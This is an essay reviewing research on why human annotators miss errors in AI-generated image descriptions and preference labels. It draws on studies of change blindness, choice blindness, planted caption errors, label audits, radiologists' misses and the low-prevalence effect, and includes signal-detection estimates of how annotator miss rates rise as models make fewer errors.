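The researchers told other students what would change, pointed it out with arrows, and asked whether they would have noticed it without this help. Students who imagined looking for a change predicted they would notice 71% of the changes, close to the actual 78%. Those who imagined an unexpected change predicted 68%, but only 38% of the eyeglasses group had noticed theirs. Telling a further group about the search for eyeglasses hardly affected their predictions, which averaged 66%.

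So people don't always overestimate themselves, but they seem to misjudge how much it matters whether they are looking for something. An annotator checking a claim about the cup is looking for the cup and may have a fair idea of how often they would catch an error there. They are more likely to overestimate their chance of noticing that the description leaves out the pot on the stove. This is only an analogy, because the students had to remember a photograph they could no longer see, and annotators don't.

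The close match between 71% and 78% can also mislead, because both figures are group averages, and one group of students made the predictions while another did the task. A group can be right about its overall success even when its members can't tell which of their own answers are wrong.

In earlier work that Beck and colleagues describe, people noticed a lamp switching from off to on more often than a blue lamp turning green, but they predicted they would notice both equally. Lamps often switch on and rarely turn green, so people apparently watched for the more likely change without knowing it. Annotators may likewise check harder for the errors they expect from a model. If a sentence mentions a cup of a certain colour, an annotator who has mostly seen invented objects might check that the cup is in the image and pay little attention to its colour, yet feel that they had checked the whole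 sentence.

*Exploiting failures in metacognition through magic* mentions a related mistake about vision at a single moment. People can be unaware that they lack colour vision towards the edge of their view. An annotator looking at the bread might therefore feel they can see the colour of everything else in the kitchen. This may not matter much on an ordinary screen, where most of the photograph is close enough to the centre of view for people to see its colours fairly well. It would matter more with a very large image viewed close up.

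People's confidence also depends on things other than how well they did. Loussouarn, Gabriel and Proust (2011), in *Exploring the informational sources of metaperception*, gave 40 students flickering photographs in which nothing changed for the first 4, 8 or 12 seconds. After finding the change, each student estimated when it had first appeared, which implied how long they thought they had missed it.

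In one phase of the experiment, the researchers gave students false feedback about how long they had taken to notice each change. If a change appeared after 8 seconds and a student found it after 20, the real time was 12 seconds. The researchers told one group half the real time (6 seconds in this example) and the other group one and a half times the real time (18 seconds).

The feedback shifted students' estimates of how well they had done in general, and the length of each search affected their estimate for that photograph. But part of every search took place before there was anything to find, so the total length of a search was a poor guide to how long the student had missed the change.

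Annotation projects may unintentionally give misleading feedback. An annotator who accepts a false claim usually hears nothing about it and gets paid, just as they would for a correct judgment. After checking a few hundred sentences without being corrected, they could reasonably believe they rarely miss anything.

### Explaining a choice one never made

People can give reasons that have little to do with what they did, so asking annotators for reasons may not help project managers who don't trust their confidence. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose between four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position as a reason.

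People may even explain a choice they didn't make. In experiments on "choice blindness", researchers secretly replace what a person chose and ask them to explain the choice. According to Wu, people choosing between photographs of faces noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. With moral and political opinions, they noticed between a third and a half.

Wu tried this with the kind of text comparison that developers use to collect preference pairs. The 50 participants, recruited online, each picked the better AI response in 20 pairs. After half of the choices, Wu showed them a single response on a new page, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a written reason. Each participant was shown the response they had rejected on four of these pages.

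Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. Allowing for chance, Wu puts the share that drew no objection at between 86% and 94%. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because Wu treats the swaps as independent, although each participant contributed four.

In one case, the question was why people call Lucifer the morning star. The participant chose a response that connected the name with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other response, in which Lucifer is itself a planet and the brightest thing in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate, citing the claim about Lucifer's brightness.

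Not every undetected swap produced such a reason. Several language models sorted the reasons by which response they fitted, and a person reviewed the results:

| What the participant wrote | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the response they chose | 18 | 9.0% |
| A reason that fitted the response they really chose | 69 | 34.5% |
| A reason that fitted the swapped response | 42 | 21.0% |
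| Vague praise that could fit either | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 reasons that fitted the swapped response are the clearest cases of people defending a choice they didn't make. The 69 that fitted the original choice are more puzzling. These participants apparently remembered what they had liked and wrote it down without objecting to the text in front of them, perhaps because they barely read it. The vague reasons aren't evidence either way, since people also write "Good response. I like it" about choices they did make.

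Some participants may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Eleven of the 50 objected to at least one swap, and nine others never objected but described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end. These nine might have blamed a fault in the website or thought they had clicked on the wrong response. Wu argues that this makes no difference to developers, who only receive the label. That is true of the data, but the difference matters when choosing a remedy, because a button for reporting a wrong response might help people who noticed a swap but wouldn't help those who didn't.

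Participants may have had only weak preferences between the responses. They agreed with the preferences already recorded in the dataset only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give about half. It is easier to forget which response you chose if the two seem almost equally good. An annotator who rejected a response because it called a blue cup red might be more likely to object if it were later presented as the one they had chosen. The experiment could not test this because it used only text.

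It also differed from the experiments on vision in testing self-monitoring. The swapped response was visible, and in 42 cases the participant had read it well enough to describe what was good about it but failed to notice that it didn't match their earlier choice. Someone who sees everything on the screen correctly can still make this mistake. In the terms used for annotators, it belongs with confident misperception, because the person gives a wrong account of their own judgment.

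For the same reason, the 91% of swaps that passed without objection is not an error rate for preference data. In an ordinary project, nobody swaps the responses, and the dataset records whatever the annotator clicked. Wu also trained reward models on deliberately corrupted labels, but chose the share of wrong labels in advance, so those experiments don't give an error rate either. The human experiment is most relevant where a project relies on annotators to confirm their own choices. If a software fault recorded the wrong responses, asking annotators to explain the recorded choices would probably not expose most of the mistakes.

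### Using confidence and reasons as a check

An annotator's confidence would be useful if their surest judgments were more often right. None of these experiments tested this with image descriptions. A project could test it by planting errors in descriptions, asking annotators to rate their confidence in each judgment, and comparing how many errors they catch at each confidence level. Without such a test, a project has little reason to skip checking the descriptions that annotators confidently accept. Low confidence is more useful because it can mark doubtful colours and unreadable labels for a second look, though an annotator who never checked a cup's colour has no reason to feel unsure about it.

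Written reasons are easier to use when the annotator rejects a claim. If the annotator writes "the cup is blue", someone else can check this against the photograph in seconds, much as they could check a box drawn around the cup. A project that collects preference pairs can also compare each reason with both responses. In Wu's experiment, this could have raised suspicions about the 69 swaps where the reason fitted the original choice, as well as the 18 that participants reported, but it would have missed the other 113.

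An annotator's reasons for accepting a claim are weaker evidence that they looked at the image, because they can take those reasons from the description. Someone could write "The cup is red and stands beside the bread" after looking at the cup or after only reading the description. A true detail that the description doesn't mention, such as a chip in the cup's rim, is better evidence that they looked. But an annotator who saw the chip may still not have compared the cup's colour with the word "red".

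## Tests of annotators against known errors and corrected labels

Researchers can count an annotator's misses if they know which descriptions are false. They can plant errors in accurate descriptions or recheck annotators' existing labels more carefully.

### One wrong noun in a short caption

Shekhar, Pezzelle and colleagues (2017), in *FOIL it! Find One mismatch between Image and Language caption*, planted errors in captions from COCO, a widely used collection of photographs with human-made captions and object labels. A program replaced one noun in each caption with the name of a similar thing, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle" or "bird" for "dog". It replaced only nouns that appeared in more than one of the photograph's original captions, and it never used the name of an object labelled in the photograph. When several false captions were possible, the researchers kept the one that a captioning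 model rated most likely.

They then asked 738 native English speakers to judge 984 captions, about half of them false. Each person judged four captions, and three people judged each caption. They said whether it was correct and, if not, marked the wrong word. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Right verdicts | False captions | Unaltered captions |
|---|---|---|
| All three people | 389 (78.9%) | 362 (73.7%) |
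| Two of the three | 77 (15.6%) | 86 (17.5%) |
| One or none | 27 (5.5%) | 43 (8.8%) |
| Total | 493 | 491 |

A majority of the three annotators caught 94.5% of the 493 false captions. Many projects have only one annotator per item, so the rate at which a single person caught errors also matters. The three people made 1,479 judgments of the false captions. Of these, 1,167 were correct judgments of captions that all three caught, and 154 were correct judgments of captions that two caught. The remaining 27 captions add between 0 and 27 correct judgments, depending on how many of them one person caught. The individual catch rate was therefore between 89% and 91%.

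If people at that level made their mistakes independently, a majority of three would miss 2% to 3% of the false captions, or 11 to 16 of them. The actual number was 27, so people tended to miss the same ones. All three people caught the error in 79% of false captions, also more than the 71% to 76% that independence would predict. We would expect both results if some errors were easy for nearly everyone and others were hard for nearly everyone. A few careless participants would not produce this pattern, because their mistakes would fall on different captions.

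Shekhar and colleagues examined the false captions that all three people had accepted. One read "A cat laying on a bed next to an opened keyboard", but the photograph showed an opened laptop. A laptop has a keyboard, so the caption is arguably true. Another described "blue and banana" birds, where "banana" had replaced "orange", and people may have read it as a colour. The researchers attributed such cases to vagueness and metaphor. Pointing out the laptop would probably not have changed anyone's verdict, so at least some of the 27 were not oversights, and people may have noticed slightly more than the catch rate suggests.

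By the same calculation, people rejected 12% to 15% of the unaltered captions, but this overstates how often they rejected correct ones. The researchers examined the unaltered captions that all three people had rejected and found that almost all were wrong. One called a bicycle a motorcycle, and another had a typo that described a brown dog as "drown". Taken at face value, the figures give a discrimination score (d′) of about 2.4 and a criterion (c) of about −0.1, so people were about as ready to reject a caption as to accept it.

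People also tended to reject false captions for the right reason. In 97% of the false captions that a majority caught, a majority marked the replaced word.

This is a good result for untrained people, but the task was easy. The captions averaged about 12 words in a sample that Saito and colleagues counted, and each false one contained a single error. The replaced noun always named something that more than one person had chosen to mention, so it resembled the central objects in the flicker experiments, which people found quickly. Nobody had to check a colour, a number or a position, or judge enough captions to get tired. AI error detectors also did better on these captions than on the model-written sentences that Saito and colleagues collected. A catch rate of 90% is therefore probably close to the best that a project can expect from one crowd worker, and the rate is probably lower for an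 error such as a wrongly coloured cup in the middle of a long description.

### Errors written into longer answers

Mickus and colleagues planted errors meant to be less obvious. Their writers imitated a language model answering questions about photographs and put one deliberate error into each answer. The error could be an invented thing, a wrong description of a real one, a miscount or misread text. The instructions encouraged writers to put the error in background objects, spatial relations or claims that had little to do with the question, as long as an annotator could find it by looking at the photograph.

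The writers produced 100 answers in each of Chinese, English, French and Italian. The researchers machine-translated each answer into the other three languages and corrected the translations by hand, which made 1,600 texts in total. They mixed these with 18,400 model-written answers. Annotators, mostly European university students, each checked about 1,250 items over a month for about €15 an hour. Three people checked each item, and the instructions told them that all the answers came from language models.

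The annotators often disagreed with the writers. Sometimes they agreed there was an error but classed it differently, for example as an invented object instead of a misdescribed one. In other cases they marked no error.

The agreement score of 0.57 for these texts implies a minimum miss rate. At that score, two annotators of the same text disagreed 21.5% of the time about whether it contained any error. When three people split two against one, two of the three pairs disagree, so about 32% of the texts must have had a split vote. Every text contained an error, so each split vote includes at least one miss, and at least 11% of all judgments were misses. If most split votes had two people accepting the text and one rejecting it, the figure would be closer to 21%.

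The true figure could be higher still, because the agreement score would be 0.57 whether all three annotators caught the error in every one of the other 68% of texts or all three missed it in every one. It would be absurd for them to have missed them all, but they could all have missed the error in some of those texts. Annotators could also mark the wrong passage and still count as having found an error. However, some misses may not have been oversights, because some of the writers' errors may have been debatable or become less clear in translation.

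Split votes were more common here than with Shekhar and colleagues' false captions, where they made up 16% to 21%. The annotators here were better trained and had more time, so the most likely reason is that the errors were harder to spot. But the two groups also differed in other ways, including the languages they worked in.

Agreement was lower still on what the models had written:

| Answers | Agreement | Split votes |
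|---|---|---|
| Written by people, one planted error each | 0.57 | 32% |
| Written by models, chosen by an AI judge to include more errors | 0.46 | 41% |
| Written by models, chosen at random | 0.41 | 44% |

Agreement on the model answers ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemma 3 to 0.30 for Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, so more than half of the votes on Qwen3-VL's answers were split. By language, it ranged from 0.50 in Chinese to 0.32 in French, although the questions in all four languages came from the same two datasets. Different people annotated each language, so some of that gap may be due to the annotators rather than the answers.

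Nobody knows in advance which of the models' claims are false, so a split vote on a model's answer could be a miss, a false alarm or a real ambiguity. We can't tell which from the planted errors, but they show that when an error is present, three paid and briefed annotators fail to agree on its presence about a third of the time.

### Errors that people notice but forgive

An annotator can also notice an error and decide that it isn't serious. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?*, asked 25 Chinese-speaking students to rate one-sentence descriptions of people on a scale from 0 to 100. Each description had one wrong detail, made by changing a single Chinese character. The students weren't told that the descriptions contained errors. In half of the trials they saw the photograph, and in the other half they saw a correct description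 in its place. These are the average ratings, calculated from the researchers' statistical model:

| Wrong detail | Rating beside the photograph | Rating beside a correct description |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 25 | 26 |
| Colour of clothing | 33 | 38 |
| Age | 53 | 51 |
| Type of clothing | 53 | 59 |

Calling a yellow shirt purple lowered a description's score by about 20 points more than calling the shirt a coat. The students also judged descriptions with gender and colour errors faster than the others.

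Sun and colleagues extended a 2020 experiment by van Miltenburg and colleagues, in which crowd workers saw the correct description as well as the photograph. In that earlier experiment, colour errors got the lowest ratings, followed by gender, type of clothing and age, but half of the differences were too small to be statistically reliable. In both experiments, colour and gender errors got lower ratings than age and clothing-type errors, but the order within each pair changed, so a fixed ranking of errors would be hard to defend. Sun and colleagues' main experiment used only eight photographs, all of people, and a wrong shirt colour may matter more to people than a wrong cup colour.

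The ratings don't measure whether students noticed the errors. An average of 53 for a wrong age could mean that everyone saw the error and found it moderately bad, or that some students missed it and gave a high rating while others saw it and gave a low one. The faster judgments for gender and colour are consistent with either explanation.

The experiments matter most for feedback data when annotators rank whole responses. An annotator may notice that one response calls a shirt a coat and still prefer it because the rest is better written or more detailed. The resulting preference pair then favours a false claim, just as it would if the annotator had missed the error. Asking annotators whether each claim is true avoids this problem, because they don't have to decide how much the error matters.

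### Audits of object labels

COCO's annotators had a simpler job than checking a description. They recorded which of 80 kinds of everyday object each photograph contained. POPE, a common test of hallucination in vision-language models, takes its correct answers from those records. For each of 500 photographs, it asks a model six questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects labelled as present and three about objects that are not.

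*RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked the answers in POPE, with two people agreeing on each verdict. The error rates varied between POPE's three versions, which choose the absent objects differently.

| Original answer | Wrong | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Absent, object chosen at random | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Absent, object common across the collection | 2.6% | 4.4% |
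| Absent, object that often appears with those in the photograph | 2.2% | 7.3% |

Across the three versions, 1.7% of the "absent" answers were wrong. Careful people could label the ambiguous cases either way, because the answers depend on definitions, such as whether a teddy bear is a bear or an airport vehicle is a car.

Most of the wrong "present" labels involved lookalikes or related objects. COCO's annotators labelled a scooter as a motorcycle, parsley as broccoli, a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella, and a separate mouse and keyboard as a laptop. They evidently saw the objects but called them by the wrong names. An annotator who mistook the scooter for a motorcycle would also accept a model's description of it as one.

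The wrong "absent" labels were mostly for things that were small or partly hidden. Annotators had overlooked people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. If a model mentioned the chairs, an annotator who overlooked them would mark a true claim as false.

The percentages make overlooking objects seem much rarer than misnaming them, partly because most kinds of object are absent from any one photograph. Suppose a photograph has four kinds of object labelled as present and 76 as absent. At the error rates for "present" labels and randomly chosen "absent" ones, it would have on average 0.37 wrong "present" labels and 0.23 wrong "absent" ones, which are much closer than the percentages. The second number is rough, since the 0.3% error rate behind it rests on only four or five wrong labels. The higher rates for common and accompanying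 objects don't show that people overlook expected objects more often, because those objects are also more likely to be in the photograph.

Correcting the labels revealed model errors that the original test had missed. In the version with randomly chosen objects, the number of times a model wrongly reported an object almost doubled for most of the models tested. For InternVL2.5-26B, it rose from 60 to 111. This model had the best average score on the original POPE but came tenth of 17 on the corrected one. It had reported many of the same motorcycles and laptops that annotators had labelled by mistake, and the original test had counted those answers as correct. Models may have learned some of these mistakes from COCO's widely available labels, or they may confuse the same lookalikes that people do. Either way, comparing a model's answers with human labels can't expose an error that appears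 in both.

Shekhar and colleagues' program for planting errors used COCO's labels to make sure the replacement noun named something absent from the image. If those labels missed an object, a supposedly false caption could have been true. Going by the figures in Neuhaus and Hein's audit, this would affect few captions.

### Counting every object

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, tried to label every object in four image collections, including 5,000 photographs from COCO. This is a stricter standard than recording whether a category is present, since one labelled person in a crowd is enough for "person" to count as present. Annotators marked objects in three rounds, each time seeing the earlier marks and adding whatever was missing. Other annotators drew a box around each marked object, and at least 11 people then said what it was.

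Relabelling the COCO photographs raised the number of labelled objects from 36,781 to 51,487, an increase of 40%. Part of the increase comes from a difference in rules, because the original labels grouped some crowded objects together and the new annotators labelled them one by one. Most of the missing objects were small. The researchers found 16,219 unlabelled objects when they counted every object that probably belonged to its class. The number fell to 2,685 when they counted only objects at least 40 pixels high whose class was clear.

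Three experts then each examined a different share of a sample of 600 photographs. They judged that the original labels missed 13.1% of the visible objects and the new ones 6.1%. The first figure is surprisingly low, because if the new labels are right, the original ones lacked more than a quarter of the objects. Perhaps the experts didn't count all the tiny or grouped objects that annotators had marked, or overlooked some too.

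The remaining 6.1% shows a weakness of many annotation procedures. An object that nobody marked in the first stage never reached the 11 people in the last one. Adding people to that last stage makes the names of marked objects more reliable but can't recover an object that everyone overlooked earlier.

Penquitt and colleagues also measured how much a suggested name influences people. When the 11 annotators chose a name for an object, they saw the name someone had already given it. People also named some of the objects without seeing a suggestion. For kitchen objects from COCO, the suggested name's share of the votes was 16.8 percentage points higher when people could see it. The difference was 4.5 points for animals, and there was no such effect in KITTI, a collection of street scenes.

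A model's description also suggests an answer. An annotator who reads "a red cup" and sees an indistinct object on the counter may call it a cup, when they might have called it a bowl without the description. Penquitt and colleagues' suggestions came from people who had looked at the photograph and were probably right most of the time, so annotators who followed them may often have chosen the correct name. If annotators follow a hallucinating model as readily, they will accept false claims. The difference between kitchens and streets suggests that how readily annotators follow suggestions depends on how easy the objects are to tell apart.

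### How newer datasets combine judgments

Datasets of checked model descriptions usually rely on several people, on the theory that one will catch what another misses. *Unblocking Fine-Grained Evaluation of Detailed Captions* (Gordon, Bitton and colleagues, 2025) used five raters for each of 10,216 sentences. The sentences came from 14 models' descriptions of 100 photographs, and each description had about seven sentences.

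Raters could answer that the photograph supported the sentence, contradicted it, or did neither, or that the sentence contained nothing to assess. The researchers counted a sentence as unsupported if a majority chose "contradicted" or "neither". Raters had to explain every rejection. For example, one model wrote that a racing car in a mural had the number 16 on its side, and raters pointed out that the number was on the front.

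Under a majority rule, a sentence counts as correct even if two of the five raters reject it and explain why. How often this rule misses a false sentence depends on how hard the error is to catch. The table shows how often different rules would catch a false sentence if raters made their mistakes independently.

| One rater's catch rate | Majority of three | Majority of five | At least one of five |
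|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | nearly 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 83% |

Majority voting works well for errors that most people catch. For an error that fewer than half of people catch, adding voters makes the result worse, because the people who noticed it are more likely to be outvoted. This could easily happen with subtle errors, such as the wrong shade on a small object.

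Rejecting a sentence whenever a single rater objects would catch far more errors, but it would also reject many more true sentences. If each rater wrongly rejects 5% of true sentences, at least one of five raters will object to 23% of them. To avoid these false alarms, someone could read the written reason for each minority objection and check it against the photograph, which takes little time when the objection is as specific as "the number is on the front".

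Saito and colleagues' review rule was similar, since one trusted annotator's objection was enough to trigger a review. To decide whom to trust, the researchers first had five annotators check 100 images, reviewed all of that work, and dropped anyone who fell short. The trusted annotators then checked 1,000 to 2,000 images each. The researchers inspected their work about every 200 images and had them redo batches that weren't good enough. The final vote gave more weight to trusted annotators, and the researchers decided the ambiguous cases themselves.

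Even under this rule, a sentence would go unreviewed if the only objection to it came from an annotator outside the trusted group. The check was also lighter for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 3, which the researchers added for a separate analysis. A single trusted annotator checked the two models' descriptions of 500 images.

### What agreement and spot checks leave out

A common way to judge the quality of such labels is to measure how often annotators agree. In *Surveying the Landscape of Image Captioning Evaluation*, Berger, Stanovsky and colleagues examined 314 image captioning papers published up to 2024. They found that the papers rarely reported agreement between annotators and that human evaluation had become less common in recent years.

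Agreement would be a good guide to misses if annotators made their mistakes independently. A project could then estimate one annotator's catch rate, without knowing where the errors were, by checking what share of the errors a second annotator found were also found by the first. If the second annotator found 100 errors and the first found 94 of them, the first's catch rate would be about 94%.

The planted errors in Shekhar and colleagues' captions make it possible to test this reasoning. If one person had caught an error, another person also caught it 92% to 94% of the time, while the real catch rate was 89% to 91%. This small difference leads to a large underestimate of the errors that nobody finds. From two people's verdicts on the 493 false captions, the method would estimate that both had missed only two or three, when both would actually have missed between 9 and 27.

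The method fails because it assumes that the errors people find are typical of all errors, when the ones they miss are harder to notice. Adding similar annotators doesn't solve this, because they are likely to find the same things hard. The perception experiments suggest that people look at the same central parts of a photograph, have similar expectations of what a kitchen contains, and stop searching once a description seems right. Annotators who share instructions and training may also make the same mistakes. For instance, if the guidelines don't specify whether a scooter counts as a motorcycle, a whole team may choose the wrong answer.

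Many projects have their own researchers check a sample of the labels. Saito and colleagues compared 539 sentences with the 100 images they described and judged 97% of the labels correct. This suggests that the labels are reliable overall, but the catch rate, the share of false sentences that annotators caught, could still vary widely because true sentences greatly outnumber false ones. About 16% of the sentences in the full dataset are labeled "incorrect". At that rate, the sample would contain about 87 of them, and a 3% error rate means about 16 wrong labels. If all 16 were false sentences that the annotators had accepted, the annotators would have missed 16 of 103 errors, a catch rate of 84%. If all 16 were true sentences marked as false, they would have missed none. The researchers don't report how many wrong labels were of each kind.

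Both calculations assume that the researchers missed nothing. They know more about hallucinations than most annotators and may have been more patient, but they looked at the same images, and they were checking many final decisions they had made themselves. Errors that were hard for the annotators to see were probably hard for the researchers to see too. The 97% is therefore best read as the share of labels that the researchers agreed with on a second, more careful look.

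Different kinds of checks would miss fewer of the same errors. A photographer's record of what was on a counter, for example, doesn't depend on anyone noticing it in the picture. An expert's description written without seeing the model's text, like those Ananthram and colleagues used, at least isn't influenced by that text.

Planted errors are more practical for most projects, since whoever plants an error knows where it is, even if every annotator misses it. They give a useful catch rate only if they resemble the errors that models make. If a program plants errors by swapping prominent nouns, the catch rate will overstate how well annotators catch wrong colours. The frequency of planted errors matters too. Half of Shekhar and colleagues' captions were false, and people who find errors that often have good reason to keep looking. Annotators checking a current model's descriptions may read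 a dozen true sentences before they reach a false one, which gives them less reason to stay alert.

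## Professional image readers and rare errors

Radiologists and airport baggage screeners also spend most of their time looking at images with nothing wrong. They are trained and know that a miss could kill someone, so their results show how well skill and motivation prevent misses.

### A gorilla in a lung scan

In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small lumps that may be cancerous. A CT scan is a stack of images, called slices, that the radiologist scrolls through. According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, each radiologist had five scans of 100 to 500 slices, with ten nodules on average. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla near a nodule. The gorilla was 48 times the size of the average nodule and faded in and out over five slices.

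Twenty of the 24 radiologists (83%) did not report the gorilla, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the slices that contained it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it. The radiologists were looking for nodules, which appear bright in these scans, and the gorilla was dark, so their task was similar to that of the people who followed the white basketball team and missed a black gorilla.

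*The invisible 800-pound gorilla* reports that none of the untrained people who did the same search noticed the gorilla. Four radiologists did, which is weak evidence that training helped. The paper also cites a finding that skilled basketball players are more likely than novices to notice a gorilla among the players, but its subtitle says expertise can increase inattentional blindness.

*Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on radiologists missing unexpected things in images. Some used things that matter to patients, such as a large breast mass, unlike a gorilla, which radiologists have no reason to look for and can miss without harming a patient. Radiologists have to report important findings even when they were looking for something else. According to *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, they rarely come across these findings by chance, because they learn what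 else to look for and may have search strategies for finding it.

Training therefore seems to teach people to look for more things, without making them much better at noticing things they aren't looking for. If this carries over to annotation, telling annotators to be careful won't do much about omissions. Telling them to look for hazards, people and readable text should work better. For example, someone looking for hazards in the kitchen photograph would probably check the stove.

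### Rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) studied whether people miss things they are looking for when those things seldom appear. In a mock baggage-screening task, people said whether each image contained a target, and the researchers varied the share of images that did, called the prevalence. When prevalence fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that miss rates have reached 40% or more in later experiments with untrained people and a prevalence of 10% or less.

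Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes how they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast screening service's ordinary work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. Six radiologists later read all 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed fewer. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because in the session the radiologists also knew they were taking part in a study and no patient was waiting. But the effect has also turned up in airport security officers and in drivers watching for road hazards, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

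How often people miss a target depends partly on how common that kind of target is. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, including 30 that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted 27% of these very rare items and 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Some items may also have been harder to recognise than others. But *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* cites several laboratory studies in which people searched for a common and a rare target at the same time and missed the rare one more often. General boredom or haste can't explain that difference, because it should affect both targets.

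Some kinds of error in image descriptions are far rarer than errors overall. Misread text is the rarest kind in Saito and colleagues' dataset, with nearly 500 examples among about 16,800 false sentences. At that share, a model with errors in 6.5% of its sentences would misread text in about one sentence in 500. An annotator could check a hundred descriptions without finding a misread jar label, such as "Honey" for "Home-made", and gradually stop reading labels.

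### Why people miss rare things

When targets are rare, people say "yes" less often, whether or not a target is present, and they spend less time on images without one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, summarises the two usual explanations: people may shift their criterion, so that they need stronger evidence before reporting a target, or they may give up searching sooner. An annotator who has shifted their criterion might notice that the cup looks bluish but let the sentence pass, while one who gives up early might never look at the cup.

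Researchers still disagree about how much each explanation contributes. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early quitting as the explanation for misses in searches through changing displays. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets at 10% or 50% prevalence and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. People in laboratory studies also miss some targets because they have pressed the "absent" key so many times that they press it again before they can stop themselves. Annotation tools that let people change an answer should prevent some of these errors.

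The right remedy depends on the cause. Telling annotators to object more readily should help with a shifted criterion, and shorter sessions should help with mind wandering. A project can get some idea of the cause from its own records. If annotators spend less and less time on the sentences they accept, early quitting or inattention is likely. If their times hold steady while they mark fewer true sentences as false, a shifted criterion is more likely.

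### What better models do to the person checking them

Models make fewer errors than they used to. Saito and colleagues found errors in 26.6% of the sentences written by ShareGPT, an image captioner released in November 2023, and in 6.5% of those written by GPT-5, released in August 2025. Signal detection theory can be used to roughly estimate how this drop might affect an annotator who is equally good at telling true sentences from false ones at both error rates.

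Suppose the annotator has a d′ of 2.5, close to the 2.4 estimated from Shekhar and colleagues' captions, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. If p is the share of sentences that are false, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

and the share of false sentences the annotator misses is

miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve back into a proportion. The rarer the errors, the larger c becomes and the more suspicious a sentence has to seem before it is worth objecting. The error rates in this table are Saito and colleagues' measurements. The misses and false alarms are calculated, and nobody observed them.

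| Model | False sentences | Misses at the best criterion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | 26.6% | 20% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 19.1% | 25% | 3.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.8% | 29% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.2% | 39% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.6% | 40% | 1.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 43% | 1.0% |

The annotator's miss rate more than doubles between ShareGPT and GPT-5, although their eyesight, effort and knowledge stay the same. They miss more because they are more reluctant to mark GPT-5's sentences as false, and this isn't carelessness, since it reduces their total mistakes. In 1,000 GPT-5 sentences, they miss 28 of the 65 false ones and wrongly mark 10 true ones as false. With the criterion that suited ShareGPT, they would miss only 13 but wrongly mark 46, making 59 mistakes instead of about 37.

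Accepted sentences from the better model, GPT-5, would still be false less often, at about 2.9% compared with 7.1% for ShareGPT. But checking removes not much more than half of GPT-5's errors, compared with about four fifths of ShareGPT's.

For feedback data meant to reduce hallucination, a miss is arguably much worse than a false alarm. If it were ten times as bad, an annotator using the best criterion for GPT-5's sentences would miss 13% of the false ones and wrongly mark about 8% of the true ones. Annotators won't know to aim for this unless someone tells them, and they may mark too few sentences if a project questions the ones they mark more often than the ones they accept.

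The example probably makes the task look too easy in one respect, because it assumes that GPT-5's errors are as noticeable as ShareGPT's. Saito and colleagues describe strong models' errors as subtle and often not apparent at first glance, though they tested this with AI detectors rather than people. Given one true and one false sentence, GPT-5 mini would rate the true one higher about 82% of the time if ShareGPT had written both, and about 64% of the time if GPT-5 had. Guessing would give 50%. If an annotator's d′ fell from 2.5 to 2.0 for GPT-5's sentences, they would miss 63% of the false ones at the best criterion.

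It also assumes that annotators know the error rate and adjust to it perfectly. In practice, annotators have to guess the rate from the errors they find, so those who miss many will think errors are rarer than they are. A direct test would mix the same false sentences into batches with different numbers of true ones and compare how many of the false sentences annotators miss in each batch.

If annotators adjust in this way, their labels will also exaggerate how much models have improved. The annotator in the example would mark about 25% of ShareGPT's sentences as false and 4.7% of GPT-5's, which would look like a fivefold improvement when the real one is fourfold. Saito and colleagues reviewed many of their annotators' labels, which should have reduced this distortion in their figures.

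### Missing the next error

Radiologists who have noticed one abnormality in an image are less likely to notice others, according to research by Berbaum and colleagues cited in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*. They may stop looking once they have found something, as the traditional name "satisfaction of search" suggests, or they may keep looking but do so less carefully or with their attention still on the first abnormality.

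*RadMatch* (2026) has related data on written reports. The researchers planted zero to seven errors in each radiology report, and four radiologists marked the errors they found. They logged an average of 1.3 errors per reading in reports with one or two planted errors, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. If the average number planted in each group was the middle of its range, those figures are 87%, 77% and 70% of the number planted. The percentage would fall like this if finding one error made a radiologist less likely to find the next, but this is weak evidence because some logged errors may not have been planted, and a radiologist may have recorded two related errors as one.

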